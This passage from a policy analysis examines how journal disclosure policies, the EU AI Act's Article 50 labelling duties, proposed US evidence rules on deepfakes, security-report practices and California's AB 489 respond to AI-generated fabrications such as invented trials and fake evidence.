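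Authors likely stay silent partly because disclosure can hurt them. *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, a 2026 preprint, argues that authors will rationally under-report their AI use if disclosure carries a risk that silence does not. In the essay contest run by *Stroke*, reviewers marked down work they suspected was AI-written, which supports this argument. The preprint proposes that journals promise not to penalise disclosure, tell reviewers how to interpret it, distinguish between different uses of AI, and give authors a way to complain.

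Those protections would make the rule fairer, but they would not give a forger any reason to confess. The better argument for disclosure is that it helps editors decide what to check, such as a reference list compiled by a chatbot. A journal that screens every reference list gets most of that benefit without having to ask authors whether they used AI.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of AI use. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must mark the output with a signal that software can detect, such as a watermark. Deployers, who use AI in the course of their work, must tell readers when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

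The duty on deployers has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* gives these dates and adds that text generated before 2 August still needs a label if someone publishes it after that date and no exception applies.

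The main exception covers text that has gone through human review or editorial control and for which a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. Under European Commission guidelines, the review must be substantive, and any material change by AI after final approval ends the exemption, according to Stephenson Harwood. Reviewers must also check facts, and the public must be able to identify whoever is responsible, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026).

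Neither the guidelines nor the code of practice that the Commission published in June 2026 is binding. The code sets out common "AI" labels and asks companies to keep records and train their staff. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that signatories commit to having policies for review before publication. About 190 organisations had signed by 31 July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Signing makes it easier to show compliance, but paper mills have no reason to sign.

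National authorities enforce Article 50 of the EU AI Act and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina (2026) considers enforcement uncertain, partly because the rules leave several key ideas to case-by-case judgment and no single marking technique meets all the Act's requirements.

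The table applies the duty on deployers to four AI-written documents. The answers are inferences from the Act and the guidelines, not official rulings.

| Document | Label required? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint about an invented drug trial | Probably, unless someone has properly reviewed it | It concerns public health and anyone can read it |
| False threat report on a public blog | Possibly | Some attacks are matters of public interest |
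| False threat report sent to a closed group | Probably not | It informs members, not the public |
| Court filing with invented cases | Probably not | It is meant to persuade a judge |

The preprint is the hardest case. Stephenson Harwood lists public health and scientific developments open to public debate among the subjects that count as matters of public interest. A drug company might argue that it wrote the preprint for cardiologists, not the public, or that its medical director had reviewed the text and taken responsibility for it. The second defence should fail, because an honest fact-check would have revealed that the trial never took place. But the authority would first have to prove that the trial was invented, and the company would then face more serious problems than a missing label.

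The preprint server would probably have no duty to label the text. Garina notes that the draft guidelines generally did not treat services that only host other people's content as deployers. The rules would cover a company outside the EU if people used the AI's output in the EU, but collecting a fine from an anonymous forger abroad would be difficult.

Whether the threat report needs a label depends on its audience. A blog post warning hospital patients that hackers have stolen their records probably concerns a matter of public interest, while a technical note on one program's memory errors may not. A security company that properly edits its blog doesn't need to label it. The guidelines also exempt source code from the provider's duty to mark output, so a fake exploit written by AI could appear on GitHub unmarked even if the AI's provider followed the rules.

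The court's own rules on verification are a much better fit for legal briefs, because a lawyer files a brief to win a case. This holds even though court files are often public and the guidelines include justice among matters of public interest.

Article 50 sets stricter rules for deepfakes than for text. The Act defines deepfakes as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real people, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. The exception for human review applies only to text, so a company might have to label an altered laboratory image even if it could leave the accompanying article unlabelled.

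Even if everyone complied, readers who took the label to mean the text might be false might distrust an accurate AI-written summary and trust a human-written report of an invented trial.

### Rules of evidence

In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, has considered two changes. Proposed Rule 707 would hold evidence openly presented as AI output to the same reliability standards as an expert's opinion. It would apply, for example, if a police officer presented a match from facial recognition software without knowing how the software works.

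Rule 707 would do little against forgers, because they do not admit that their evidence came from AI. The rule has also divided lawyers. The Justice Department argued that existing rules already apply and that the new one would create problems "where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the text would encourage parties to present unreliable evidence. Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee has since revised the draft so that a party would ordinarily need an expert.

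The second change, a draft Rule 901(c), addresses fabrication. At present, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from someone who recognises the voice is usually sufficient. Under the draft, if the opposing party presented enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the recording, the party offering it would have to meet a higher standard and convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

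Suppose a landlord offers as evidence a voicemail in which a tenant seems to threaten her. The tenant could not force an inquiry just by pointing out that AI can imitate voices. If he produced phone records showing no call at that time, the landlord would have to do more than say that she recognised his voice. She might need the original phone, the phone company's records or an expert. It is less clear whether the tenant's sworn statement that he never left the message would be enough. If it were, almost anyone willing to lie under oath could impose that expense on an opponent, but otherwise an honest tenant who could not afford an expert might have no way to challenge a good forgery.

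The committee decided in May 2026 not to propose Rule 901(c) yet, because courts had seen few disputed deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced such a dispute. But a forgery that fools everyone never causes a dispute, so the survey does not measure how many fakes go undetected. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises an article that casts doubt on the present rules' premise that judges and juries can tell real media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work.

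One judge in the survey mentioned a case in which an informant gave the US government fabricated audiovisual material, which led to an indictment in Texas. The government later dropped the case without giving a reason on the public record, and the fabrication was disclosed in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, found no sign that a forensic examination had exposed the material. Nobody has established that AI produced it. Draft Rule 901(c) might not have helped, since the defendant would first have needed evidence of the fabrication.

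As of December 2026, neither rule is in force. The committee sent both for discussion with technical experts, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October to ask whether they were needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, Rule 707 could be years away. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put it more than three years from taking effect as of May. The committee knows its process is slow, and it intends to keep a finished version of Rule 901(c) ready in case deepfakes become common.

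Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. That duty would not have covered the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who had no lawyer. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes the council's guidance to judges on applying existing law. Under the guidance, judges should not accept a claim that a recording is fake just because deepfake technology exists, but they should look at the other evidence before dismissing the claim. The guidance is not binding, but it could reach judges much sooner than a new rule.

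### Rules for security reports

The rules for reporting security flaws are mostly private terms. A bug bounty sets conditions for payment, such as a working demonstration of the flaw, and its organisers can refuse to pay people who submit false reports, or ban them. These penalties are weak because a banned reporter can open another account. Bans failed at curl. False reports stopped after it ended payments, but that was probably only part of the reason.

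Daniel Stenberg had also considered charging a fee for each report and refunding it if the flaw was real, but thought this would be hostile to newcomers. With a $50 fee, someone who was right 5 percent of the time would lose an average of $47.50 per report, while someone who was right 90 percent of the time would lose $5. The fee would discourage people who submit whatever a chatbot produces. It would do little to stop a saboteur, and it might deter a student who had found a serious flaw but was unsure of it.

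The most useful rule for official databases would be to require them to contact a program's developers before publishing a flaw. Some projects have achieved something close to this by becoming authorised issuers of CVE numbers for their own software, as curl did in 2024. Someone who invents a curl flaw then has to convince people who know the code. But a company that issues its own numbers can also play down a real flaw, so people who find flaws need a way to appeal.

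Groups that share threat intelligence generally vet their members and can expel any that send false reports. Vetting keeps out most strangers, but not an attacker who takes over a member's account. Many groups also use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that set limits on how widely recipients may share a report. The labels do not indicate whether the report is true, and a strict label can prevent a member from asking an outside expert to check it.

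Harsher penalties for false reports of cyberattacks could do more harm than good. Early reports often contain honest mistakes, and a hospital that risked a fine for each mistake might wait until it was certain before warning others. Penalties make more sense for those who knew a report was false or repeatedly failed to check their reports.

### Rules on impersonating professionals

California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using titles or phrases that falsely suggest a licensed human professional is providing health care or advice. The ban covers both advertising and the AI system itself. The state's licensing boards enforce the law, and each prohibited use counts as a separate violation. Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

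AB 489 is easy for honest companies to follow, since they can describe a chatbot as a chatbot. It would apply to a company that knowingly presented its chatbot as a doctor, even if the advice was sound. But a chatbot could tell patients to stop taking their medicine without breaking this law, as long as it did not pose as a clinician. The law also does not cover a person who asks a chatbot to write up an invented trial. Other laws already banned people from calling themselves doctors without a licence.

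### Is existing law enough?

Some critics doubt that new rules are needed, because existing law already covers the worst cases. Scott Reuben, an American anaesthetist, invented data for painkiller studies, some of them funded by drug companies. In 2010, a judge sentenced him to six months in prison for health care fraud. The informant in Texas faced an obstruction charge whether or not AI had made the recording. Someone who reports a made-up software flaw to collect a bounty is also trying to obtain money by deception, which is fraud in most countries.

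The objection is largely right about punishment, and there is little reason to treat an invented trial more harshly because a chatbot wrote it. But no one can be punished for a fraud until someone discovers it. Reuben had been inventing data since at least 1996, and the hospital began to uncover it in 2008, when a routine audit found that two of the studies lacked ethics approval. Heavier penalties would not have exposed the fraud sooner, but a journal that demanded patient records might have.

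Existing law also has gaps. Someone who posts a false advisory about SQLite and asks for nothing in return may not be committing fraud, which often requires an attempt to gain money or property. American rules on research misconduct cover intentional, knowing or reckless fabrication, so they could apply to an author who never opened the references a chatbot supplied. But the federal rules apply only to publicly funded research, and proving recklessness takes an investigation. Florida's rule on court citations avoids that difficulty because a judge only has to establish that the cited case does not exist.

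Some enforcement in medicine does not depend on an author's word. When a company seeks approval for a new drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can send inspectors to the hospitals that ran the trials to compare the reported results with patients' records. An academic trial of an old drug may never face such an inspection, even if it changes what doctors prescribe.
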